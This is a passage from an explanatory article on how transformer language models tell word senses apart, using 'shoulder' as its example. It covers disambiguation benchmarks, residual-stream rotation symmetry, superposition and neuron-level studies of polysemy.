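# How a language model tells a painful shoulder from the shoulder of a road, and why its weights do not readily show it

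## What does a model have to do to tell one "shoulder" from the other?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Many common words have more than one meaning, so the program can get those probabilities right only if its arithmetic somehow keeps the meanings apart. Two unfinished sentences show the problem in a small space:

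> He checked the painful shoulder, which is part of the

> He checked the gravel shoulder, which is part of the

A good model should give "body" a much higher probability than "road" after the pain sentence, and the reverse after the road sentence. The sentences differ in only one word, "painful" or "gravel", so the model has to use that word to tell them apart. The question is how the word changes a prediction seven words later.

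Researchers call the task word-sense disambiguation: a word has several senses, and a system must find the one that the writer meant. The problem is older than most of computing. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, traces it to a 1949 memorandum on machine translation, in which Warren Weaver warned that word-for-word substitution would fail. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, write the task as a formula. Let w be the word, c its context and S(w) the list of senses that a dictionary gives for w. The right sense s* is then

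s* = argmax P(s | w, c), over all s in S(w),

which means the sense on the list with the highest probability, given the word and its context. Nobody hands a language model such a list when it continues the pain sentence. Its basic training consists of predicting the next word, and whatever skill it has at telling senses apart is a by-product of that.

The two senses of "shoulder" are related, since a road has a strip along its side much as a body has a shoulder beside the neck. Linguists call a word with related senses polysemous. They call words like "bat" the animal and "bat" the wooden club, which share a spelling by accident, homonyms. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024) gives the mouth of a river as an example of a sense that arose by metaphor, and the shoulder of a road looks like another. It cites estimates that about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings, while 40% of the frequent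 ones are polysemous, so "shoulder" is the more typical case. It is probably also the harder one, because human annotators separate related senses less consistently than unrelated ones, and related senses may well share part of their representation inside a model.

### From "painful" to "body"

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network, and processes text from left to right. It processes the pain sentence roughly as follows, with some rescaling steps left out.

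A fixed routine first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: He / checked / the / painful / shoulder / , / which / is / part / of / the. This gives eleven tokens if the vocabulary contains each of these words whole. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, in a table filled in during training. The table has a single row for "shoulder", whether it means the body part or the roadside, so both sentences start with the same numbers at position five.

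From there on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds its output to it. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, move information between positions. At position five, a head compares a "query" computed from the vector there with a "key" computed from the vector at each position from one to five. It converts the resulting scores into shares a(5, j), which are positive and sum to one, and adds to the stream at position five

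Σ a(5, j) · M x(j), for j = 1 to 5,

where x(j) is the vector at position j and M is a matrix belonging to the head. Suppose, to invent a number, that some head puts a share of 0.7 on "painful". Then most of what it adds at "shoulder" is a transformed copy of the vector for "painful", and the stream there no longer matches the one in the road sentence.

The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each position separately. It computes many intermediate values, called neurons, from the vector at that position and adds a weighted combination of them back to the stream. At "shoulder", the traces of "painful" and "shoulder" have so far only been added together in one vector. An MLP block can combine them into something that neither word supplies alone.

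The prediction comes from the final "the". The model multiplies the vector there by an output matrix, which gives every token t in the vocabulary a score z(t), and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u.

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "body" scored 3 points (another invented number) above "road", it would be about 20 times as probable, since e³ is about 20.

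This layout shows, without a look inside any particular model, that the stream at "shoulder" can differ between the two sentences only if some head carried information there from position four. Likewise, the ending can differ only if something that began at position four reached position eleven. The layout doesn't determine the route. The information could go straight to the end, stop at "shoulder" on the way, or pass through the comma and "which".

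A model uses two kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse, weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training fixed: the lookup table, the matrices in the heads and MLP blocks, and the output matrix. They are the same for both sentences and for every other text. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights for one input, such as the stream at "shoulder" in the pain sentence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random weights, and over trillions of predictions an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct next word slightly more likely each time. Nobody writes a rule for "shoulder". Researchers can print every weight and record every activation and still be unable to explain how the model tells the two meanings apart.

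Word order matters because the attention sum at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. In "My shoulder hurts", "My" already suggests the body, but "hurts" comes too late to affect the vector at "shoulder". That vector is the same whatever follows, so the model can use "hurts" only at "hurts" itself or later. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) works around this by feeding a text to the model twice. Early words in the second copy can pick up information from the end of the text, since the whole first copy comes before them, and tests with the model Mistral-7B confirmed that they do.

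The difficulty does not arise in the pain and road sentences, because the clue comes before "shoulder", but it affects which older research applies. Much of the work on word senses inside networks used BERT and its relatives, which process a sentence in both directions at once, so findings about BERT's vector at an ambiguous word may not hold for a left-to-right model.

### How well models do it

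Judging by their answers, models are good at telling word senses apart. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sentence, a target word and that word's definitions from WordNet, the standard sense dictionary in this research, and asked for the right definition. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched ConSeC, a system built only for disambiguation. GPT-4o's F1 score, which here is close to the percentage correct, was 82.3 without worked examples and 83.2 with a few. It scored 45.6 on a set of hard items that the specialised systems had got wrong. In another test, two models explained the word freely, without a list of definitions. An expert accepted 96 to 97% of GPT-4o's explanations and up to 98% of Llama-3.3-70B's, which did best on sentences from news sources.

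On a shared sample of 400 items, a human expert scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. Newer models have closed most of that gap. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 items. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%, which is too close to rank them.

Part of that rise comes from better labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored only 85.4% against the benchmark's original labels and 91.8% against an earlier correction of them. There is some reason for suspicion, because a panel of models built around GPT-5.5 picked which labels to review, and most of the team works at Glite, a firm that is building a dictionary for language learners. But three lexicographers made the decisions without knowing which sense any model preferred, and Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained nearly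 as much from the new labels as GPT-5.5 did. The best model now gets 92.1% on the older labels, which were used to score the human expert. The top models therefore seem roughly level with human experts on ordinary items, but still somewhat below expert reviewers on the hardest fine distinctions.

Lexicographers dispute how many senses a word has, and WordNet splits them very finely. When Philippov and colleagues merged the finest splits, the three leading models scored 98.6 to 98.7%. These scores matter more for "shoulder" because the distinction between a body part and a roadside is very coarse.

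These tests list the candidate senses for the model, which helps. Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3-70B choose between coarse senses of 20 ambiguous words, and it was right 97.0% of the time. When they asked instead whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences, the model scored 95.3% with the senses listed and 85.9% without. Human evaluators attributed many of the apparent errors to disagreement over where one sense ends and another begins.

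Language models are weakest on rare senses and indirect clues. Navigli reports that GPT-4 found a suitable translation only about 70% of the time on a benchmark built around ambiguous words, many of them in their less common senses. He concludes that few applications still need a separate module for disambiguation, but that testing it exposes failures that general scores hide. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), GPT-4o rated how plausible one sense of a homonym was in a five-sentence story, and its ratings correlated only fairly well with human ones (0.731). Both results come from models well behind today's best.

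### Three ways to get both sentences right

Accuracy figures don't show how a model gets from "gravel" to "road", because quite different procedures would complete both example sentences correctly.

A model might determine which sense is meant at the word "shoulder" itself. An attention head there would copy information from "painful", and the MLP blocks would combine the two words into something like "shoulder, the body part". At the final "the", another head would copy the result from "shoulder".

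The model might rely on the sentence's topic. Attention heads at the final "the" would gather a little information from every content word in the sentence, and the model would base its prediction on whether the mixture resembles medical text or text about roads. In that case, no position would ever represent which sense of "shoulder" is meant.

The model might instead take a shortcut. An attention head at the final "the" would put nearly all its attention on "painful", and the vector for "painful" would directly raise the score of "body", whatever noun came in between.

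Topic and shortcut both rest on real regularities in language. Navigli recalls two principles that David Yarowsky used in 1995. The first, "one sense per collocation", is that the words right next to an ambiguous word usually fix its sense. The second, "one sense per discourse", is that a word rarely changes sense within one text. Yarowsky built working classifiers on these principles, and a network trained on large amounts of text could easily learn to use the same regularities.

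New sentences can pull the procedures apart. The endings below follow from the definitions just given; they are not measurements.

| Unfinished sentence | Sense settled at the word | Topic | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon, the nurse and the patient stood on the gravel shoulder, which is part of the | road | body | road |
| After a painful delay the driver pulled onto the shoulder, which is part of the | road | road | body |
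| The shoulder was painful, and it is part of the | default sense | body | body |
| The shoulder was gravel, and it is part of the | same default sense | road | road |

A model that goes by topic misreads the surgeon sentence, and one that relies on the shortcut misreads the sentence about the painful delay. The last two sentences are identical up to and including "shoulder", so a model that could work out the word's meaning only at that point would have to give both the same ending.

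Researchers have built traps of this kind on a larger scale. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that inserts one "attractor" word, chosen for its ties to the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, to make a translation system choose that sense. In *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024) found that models that scored well on ordinary tests struggled with homonyms in misleading contexts, and that two much smaller models, T5-large and BERT-large, beat GPT-4o on one of their test sets. These failures suggest that the models may have relied on topic or a shortcut.

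Another result, however, suggests that GPT-4 also uses the ambiguous word itself. Navigli describes a test by Yae and colleagues that replaced the word with an invented one and kept the original senses as options. GPT-4 scored about 56%, down from about 70% on ordinary items. A model that relied only on the surrounding words should have scored the same on both. Models may use more than one procedure. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models using different procedures for variations of one task, in ways that seem arbitrary.

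Even a perfect set of trap sentences would not show at which word a model works out the sense of "shoulder". A model that completes all four sentences in the table correctly (road, road, body, road) cannot be using any of the three procedures in pure form. It might settle the sense at "shoulder" when the clue comes early and at a later word when the clue comes late. Or it might do nothing at "shoulder", wait for the final "the", and fetch and combine "gravel" and "shoulder" there. Both kinds of model could give the same answer to every sentence anyone tries.

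We can't simply ask the model, either. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that models did not reliably identify ambiguity when asked directly. But probes, which are small classifiers trained on the same models' activations, detected it with accuracy sometimes above 90%. A model's activations can evidently contain information that is missing from its answers.

### What would count as an explanation

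Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025).

Researchers disagree about what the term "mechanistic interpretability" covers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in 2020 in work on image models. A year later, his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term. The strictest requires a causal claim at the level of the network's intermediate representations, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The third indicates membership of a particular research community, and the fourth refers to the whole field of AI interpretability.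 *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that probing, for example, existed long before the label and now often counts as mechanistic.

The strict use fits the question about "shoulder" best. It excludes tests based only on inputs and outputs, which failed to distinguish a model that settles the sense at "shoulder" from one that waits for the final "the". It also excludes bare correlations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition with the same core, under which a valid explanation is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces a causal chain step by step, and yields predictions that could turn out false.

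People who have to vouch for a model's safety have a practical reason to want this. A test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, so a model that relies on a shortcut will pass until it meets a case where the shortcut fails. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers worried about AI safety formed the community around the term.

A full answer has to say what the model represents, which could be a sense of "shoulder", only a topic, or nothing beyond the word "painful". It also has to say where the model represents this, by token position, layer and direction within the vector. There may be no clean location, because a model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting them overlap slightly (superposition). The answer then has to explain how the model computes the representation, including which heads move the clue and what the MLP blocks do with it. Finally,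 it has to show that the output depends on the representation, because a difference between the two sentences could be readable at "shoulder" without affecting the choice between "body" and "road".

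## Why can the answer not be read from the weights or from single neurons?

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so they are an obvious place to look for what the model has learned about "shoulder". The table below shows how many weights are used to process one token in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and in the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The layer and neuron counts come from Ait Hou and Hwa's *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a study of ambiguous words. The other figures follow from the published matrix sizes.

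| | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Numbers in the residual stream at each position | 768 | 8,192 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 28,672 |
| MLP neurons in all layers | 36,864 | 2,293,760 |
| Weights in the attention heads | 28 million | 12 billion |
| Weights in the MLP blocks | 57 million | 56 billion |
| Weights in the output matrix | 39 million | 0.3 billion |
| Weights used for one token | 124 million | 69 billion |

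GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-70B use nearly all their weights on every token. The main exception is the lookup table, where each token needs only its own row, but GPT-2 also uses the whole table as its output matrix. Someone reading one weight per second would need almost four years for GPT-2 and almost 2,200 years for LLaMA-2-70B. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights on each token, but in the large ones that is still billions of weights.

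Even a patient reader could not find the answer by inspecting the weights one at a time. For example, the weight in GPT-2 that connects coordinate 412 of the residual stream to neuron 2,000 in the sixth layer might be -0.03. The file contains no description of what this weight is for. The model multiplies the number at coordinate 412 by -0.03 and adds the result to 767 other such products. It does this at every token of any text it processes, including "shoulder" in both the pain sentence and the road sentence. The weight therefore cannot by itself hold the difference between the two sentences. Its effect depends on what coordinate 412 represents and on what the rest of the model does with neuron 2,000.

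The coordinate may not stand for any one thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Paul Smolensky with pointing out in 1986 that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual neurons. A concept can instead be a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. The reason to expect one in the residual stream is partly mathematical.

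### The residual stream has no fixed axes

Suppose that two coordinates of the stream at "shoulder" are (2, 0) in the pain sentence and (0, 2) in the road sentence. These numbers are invented for convenience, so that the first coordinate means "body" and the second means "road". Suppose also that a neuron in the next MLP block multiplies the two coordinates by weights (1, -1) and adds the results. It receives 2 in the pain sentence and -2 in the road sentence.

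If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the two vectors become (1.41, 1.41) and (-1.41, 1.41). If the neuron's weights rotate as well, from (1, -1) to (1.41, 0), the neuron still receives 2 and -2. But the two sentences now have the same second coordinate and differ only in the sign of the first. A person inspecting the coordinates would describe the two versions differently, even though the neuron behaves the same in both.

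The same thing works for a whole model. Let x be the residual stream at some position and R any rotation of it, so that the new stream is Rx. Replace every matrix A that reads from the stream by ARᵀ, and every matrix B that writes to it by RB. The matrix M of an attention head does both, so it becomes RMRᵀ. The rows of the lookup table rotate too. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix,

(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax,

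and every head and every neuron receives exactly the numbers it received before. The probabilities of "body" and "road" stay the same, up to rounding, for every possible sentence.

There is a condition, which concerns normalisation. Before each attention step and each MLP block, the model rescales the stream, and this rescaling must treat all directions alike. Llama 3 uses a method called RMSNorm, which turns each coordinate xᵢ into

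xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor depends only on the length of the vector, and a rotation preserves length. But the model then multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor of its own, which would break the symmetry. One therefore has to merge those factors into the matrices that come next before rotating anything, and this leaves the outputs unchanged. GPT-2's method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Here one can build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, or else allow only rotations that leave that direction alone.

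So infinitely many weight files define the same model, and in most of them coordinate 412 is a different mixture. We therefore can't assume that any given coordinate has a meaning. Coordinates in a real model may still be meaningful, because common training algorithms adjust each weight on its own scale, which can favour some axes over others.

### Neurons do have fixed axes

The neurons inside an MLP block are another matter. The block computes h = f(Wx) and adds Vh to the stream, where W and V are its matrices, h is the list of neuron activations and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (GPT-2 and Llama use smoother relatives of it.)

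Rotating h would change what the network computes. If two neurons receive (1, -1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, -1). Because the results differ, adjusting the matrices on either side cannot compensate for the rotation. The neurons can be reordered, but that only changes their numbering. Researchers call the axes defined by these neurons a privileged basis.

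Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each unit by its influence on that preference, kept the highest-scoring units and set all the others to their average values. Preserving the preference took about a hundredth as many units when the units were neuron activations as when they were coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 at each token position, preserved the preference almost completely. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. Subject-verb agreement is simpler than word sense, but if any single numbers in a language model have readable meanings, neuron activations are the best candidates.

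For years most researchers thought that single neurons did not correspond to single features. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for features in language models by training probes that could use only k neurons, and varied k. If a probe detects a feature well with k = 1, some neuron is nearly dedicated to that feature, but if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the feature is distributed over many neurons.

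### Three features in two dimensions

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed superposition, the most influential explanation of why training would produce a neuron with several unrelated functions. They showed that small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data give their features overlapping directions when each feature is rarely active.

The smallest example fits in a plane. Suppose a model has two dimensions to spare and three features to store, with the invented labels "body", "road" and "music". It can give each a vector of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

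v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (-1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (-1/2, -√3/2).

The dot product of any two of these vectors is cos 120°, or -1/2. The model stores the active features by adding their vectors, and reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's own vector.

If only "body" is active, the stored vector is v₁, and the three features read back as (1, -0.5, -0.5). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If "body" and "road" are both active, the stored vector is v₁ + v₂, which reads back as (0.5, 0.5, -1) and, after ReLU, as (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two features appear, but at half strength. Doubling every reading would fix this, but "body" would then read as 2 when it is the only active feature. If all three features are active, their vectors sum to zero, so all three read as 0.

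The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely overlap. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then in 99% of the cases where any feature is active, only one is, and the model recovers it perfectly. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active together in 57% of such cases. The alternative, storing two features at right angles and losing the third altogether, is worse if overlaps are rare. Most texts concern neither shoulders nor road repairs, so features of this kind are good candidates for this arrangement.

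The first coordinate is 1 for "body" and -0.5 for both "road" and "music", so a value of -0.5 alone does not show which of the two is active. In the rotated pain and road example, turning the axes back by 45 degrees gave each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do that here, because there are three features and a plane has only two perpendicular directions. Superposition is therefore a harder obstacle than an unlucky choice of axes, and it would make single units hard to read even if every feature were perfectly sharp.

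In a space with many dimensions, the overlaps are much smaller than 1/2. The overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is the dot product of their unit vectors. If we choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the overlap is 1/√d. This is about 0.036 for d = 768, the width of GPT-2, and about 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

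The small errors add up slowly because they partly cancel. With ten other features active at full strength, the typical error in reading one feature is √(10/d), or 0.11 in GPT-2 and 0.05 in the larger model. With a hundred active features, it is 0.36 and 0.16. A trained model can do better than random directions by putting features that often occur together at right angles.

### What has held up since 2022

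Some overlap in the residual stream is hard to avoid, whatever the neurons represent. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation. GPT-2 has 48 neurons for every dimension of its stream and LLaMA-2-70B has 280, so these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggests neural networks encode features in overlapping directions.

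The explanation of polysemantic neurons is in more doubt. Ait Hou and Hwa cite research by Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose in networks that had no shortage of room. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader challenge. He had helped find the original evidence, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argued that he and others had misread it. By his account, unrelated things seldom share a neuron. He says a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detects a pointed, V-shaped contour found in both.

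His most interesting evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with some later design improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he judges 99 to 100% of them interpretable in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks packed unrelated things together for lack of room, the small versions should have had the most neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. His evidence for language models is more preliminary, and his main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to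 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata himself points out. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a model in which he could interpret 1.7% in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because both the tools and the standard for success have changed. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* makes the same complaint about comparing the old 1.7% with the new 90%, which also comes from a different model. IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the essay interesting but no significant change to the big picture. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and, according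 to Hindustan Times, doubts that partial readings of neurons can ever guarantee a complete account of a model.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper since published by Goodfire, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation. Its examples include a neuron for "Colorado" that is occasionally used for "tornado", which shares its ending but very little of its meaning.

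*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, provides somewhat more independent support. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the stream, whereas most earlier work studied what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, though the same neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed, but the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

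One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible if we look only at its inputs, but its output has one simple function, which is to supply a name. A neuron that is active for both a painful shoulder and the gravel shoulder of a road might likewise have a simpler function than its inputs suggest.

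### Two ideas or one word?

If such a neuron fires for both shoulders, there are at least two possible reasons. Superposition may have put two separate meanings on one neuron, or the neuron may respond to the word "shoulder" itself, either before the model has worked out which sense applies or regardless of the sense. Standard measures of polysemantic neurons do not distinguish these cases. Ait Hou and Hwa try to separate them by comparing pairs of sentences that share a word, a sense, both or neither. The pairs below illustrate the design and do not come from their data.

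| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | painful shoulder / dislocated shoulder | painful shoulder / gravel shoulder |
| **Different word** | gravel shoulder / grassy verge | painful shoulder / old piano |

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, and chose two clearly different senses for each. They ran the sentences through nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion weights. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the ambiguous word, or at its last piece if the model had split it. They then measured how similar the two lists of activations were for each pair of sentences. Their main measure was the cosine, the dot product of the two lists after both are scaled to length one.

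In all nine models, pairs with the same word but different senses were more similar on average than pairs with different words and the same sense. In LLaMA-2-70B the averages were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a lexical ratio,

R = (PS - SYN) / (SL - CL),

where PS stands for the average similarity with the same word and a different sense, SYN for a different word with the same sense, SL for the same word and sense, and CL for neither in common. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a small rise on the way.

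It is easy to misread R as the share of the similarity that comes from the word. Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount a to the similarity and sharing a sense adds b, with no interaction between them. Then PS - SYN is a - b and SL - CL is a + b, so

R = (a - b) / (a + b), and the word's share a / (a + b) = (1 + R) / 2.

R would be zero if the word and the sense mattered equally. A ratio of 0.74 means the word accounts for about 87% of the added similarity, and 0.29 means about 65%. Even in GPT-2's last layer, the word matters nearly twice as much as the sense.

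This is good evidence that neurons at an ambiguous word respond largely to the word itself, but the comparison is biased towards the word in two ways. Synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing (a verge is not quite a shoulder), which makes the effect of meaning look smaller than it is. In SemCor's ordinary prose, the clue to the meaning also often comes after the word, so it cannot affect the neurons at that word in a left-to-right model such as GPT-2. BERT, which uses the context on both sides of a word, has a lower ratio than GPT-2 in every layer, with a minimum of 0.21.

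The model itself also seems to add little emphasis on the word. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio for the raw rows of GPT-2's lookup table and got 0.71. They take the slight rise to 0.74 in the first layer as a sign that the model amplifies the effect, but the ratio falls to 0.63 in the second layer. The simpler reading is that each occurrence of a word starts from the same row, and context gradually makes the occurrences less alike.

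### Neurons that respond to one sense

Next, Ait Hou and Hwa sorted the individual neurons. For each word and neuron, they took the difference between the neuron's average activations for the word's two senses and divided it by the typical spread within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In every layer of GPT-2, between 22 and 27 of the 3,072 neurons were sense-selective, which is under 1%.

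Even that small number may be partly due to chance, because each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. A neuron whose activations were normally distributed noise would still pass the threshold of 2 about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, and 0.03% of the time with ten. Most of the selective neurons are probably genuine for words with about ten sentences per sense, which is the average, but chance alone could produce all of them for the words with the fewest sentences.

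Ait Hou and Hwa then trained probes to predict a word's sense from each group of neurons in GPT-2. Accuracy was 91.1% with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. When the task was to identify the word instead of its sense, accuracy was about 85% for every group. The neurons therefore seem to divide cleanly into those that encode only the word and a few that also encode its sense.

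The 91.1% may be too high, because Ait Hou and Hwa used the same sense labels to choose the neurons and to score the probes. They did test the probes on new sentences, leaving one sentence out of the training in each round. But they describe no separate set of sentences for choosing the neurons, so the sentence left out had apparently already helped to determine which neurons were used. With tens of thousands of neurons and about twenty sentences per word, some neurons will separate the two senses by chance, and this procedure would count that toward the score.

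The 41.9% is also odd, because guessing between two equally common senses should give 50%. Ait Hou and Hwa call it "near chance" and don't explain the shortfall. It probably comes from how the neurons were selected and tested. They were chosen because their averages for the two senses match over all the sentences, so leaving one sentence out moves the average for its sense away from the missing activation, and the other sense's average is then nearer. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 3 in two sentences about the body, and the same in two sentences about roads. Both averages are 2, so the neuron counts as perfectly blind. If the body sentence with the 3 is left out, the body average falls to 1 while the road average stays at 2, and a probe that picks the nearer average wrongly assigns the 3 to "road". The same happens with each of the other three sentences, so the probe scores zero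 out of four.

The balance of labels can have a similar effect. With ten sentences for each sense, leaving one out for testing leaves nine of its sense and ten of the other in training. Ait Hou and Hwa strongly restrained their probes to prevent overfitting, and a restrained probe that detects no signal tends to predict the more common label, which here is always the wrong one. A score of 41.9% therefore does not show that the neurons lack information about the sense.

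Another test in the same study found a much smaller gap between sense-selective neurons and those classed as blind to sense, about 6 points instead of 49. It used 20 ambiguous nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, defined the selective group more loosely, and left out a fifth of the sentences at a time. Sense-selective neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3%, and the supposedly blind ones 83.6%, though some of that last score may come from favouring the more common sense.

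To answer the charge of circularity, Ait Hou and Hwa also selected neurons without using sense labels, by looking for those that fired consistently for one word and differently for others. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. This only partly answers the charge. With ten sentences per sense, about 72% of pure-noise neurons would fall below the threshold of 0.5, so the 67.3% means little without the same figure for neurons in general. A search for neurons that are consistent across all uses of a word also tends to miss those whose activation changes with the sense.

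They also ablated groups of neurons in GPT-2, setting them to their average values, for 53 words. They then measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. Ablating the neurons selective for one of the two senses, labelled B, raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. For sense A the rise was 0.55, and ablating the sense-blind neurons had almost no effect. But ablating random neurons lowered perplexity for sense A by 0.64, so only the result for sense B is clearly larger than the noise. Ablating the selective neurons also had a larger effect on the model's whole set of predictions, by a factor of three to five in the small models but only 1.2 to 2.1 in those with 12 to 13 billion weights.

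Ait Hou and Hwa also studied directions in the activations, not just single neurons. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word itself, which should leave mainly the effect of the word form. They then found the directions in which these differences were largest. In GPT-2, removing 20 of these directions, under 1% of the 3,072 dimensions, cut the lexical ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 made sharing a sense matter more than sharing a word.

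Word form may occupy such a small subspace, but 50 directions can capture nearly everything in 62 difference vectors, so removing them is almost certain to produce the reversal on those same words. A test on other words would be more informative. The published figures also appear to contain a sign error. They show same-word similarity rising and synonym similarity falling as the directions are removed, which would widen the gap. With the signs swapped, the figures match the narrowing that Ait Hou and Hwa report.

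A neuron that fires for both senses of "shoulder" may well be responding to the word itself, so its activity is weak evidence that it stores two unrelated ideas. It is less clear how many such neurons researchers have misjudged. Ait Hou and Hwa estimate that, for neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of ambiguous inputs that activate them share a word form. Yet their correction, which they call conservative, removes the polysemantic label from only about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, and they do not deny that superposition exists.

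The 83.6% from "blind" neurons is a reason to look for the sense of "shoulder" in many neurons together. Suppose a neuron's average activation differs between the two senses by only 0.3 times its normal spread, well inside the range that counts as blind. A guess based on that neuron alone would be right about 56% of the time. But if a hundred such neurons varied independently, their combined difference would be three times the spread (0.3 × √100), and a guess based on all of them would be right about 93% of the time.

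## What can be read from the activations at the word?

If a hundred weakly informative neurons can together reveal which shoulder a sentence is about, the next step is to read the whole vector at the word. Suppose someone collects a few hundred sentences containing "shoulder", half about bodies and half about roads, with the clue always before the word. They run a left-to-right model on each sentence and record the residual stream at "shoulder" after every layer. Each layer gives a few hundred points, in a space of 4,096 dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B. If the model has moved information from the clue to "shoulder", the body points and the road points should lie in different regions.

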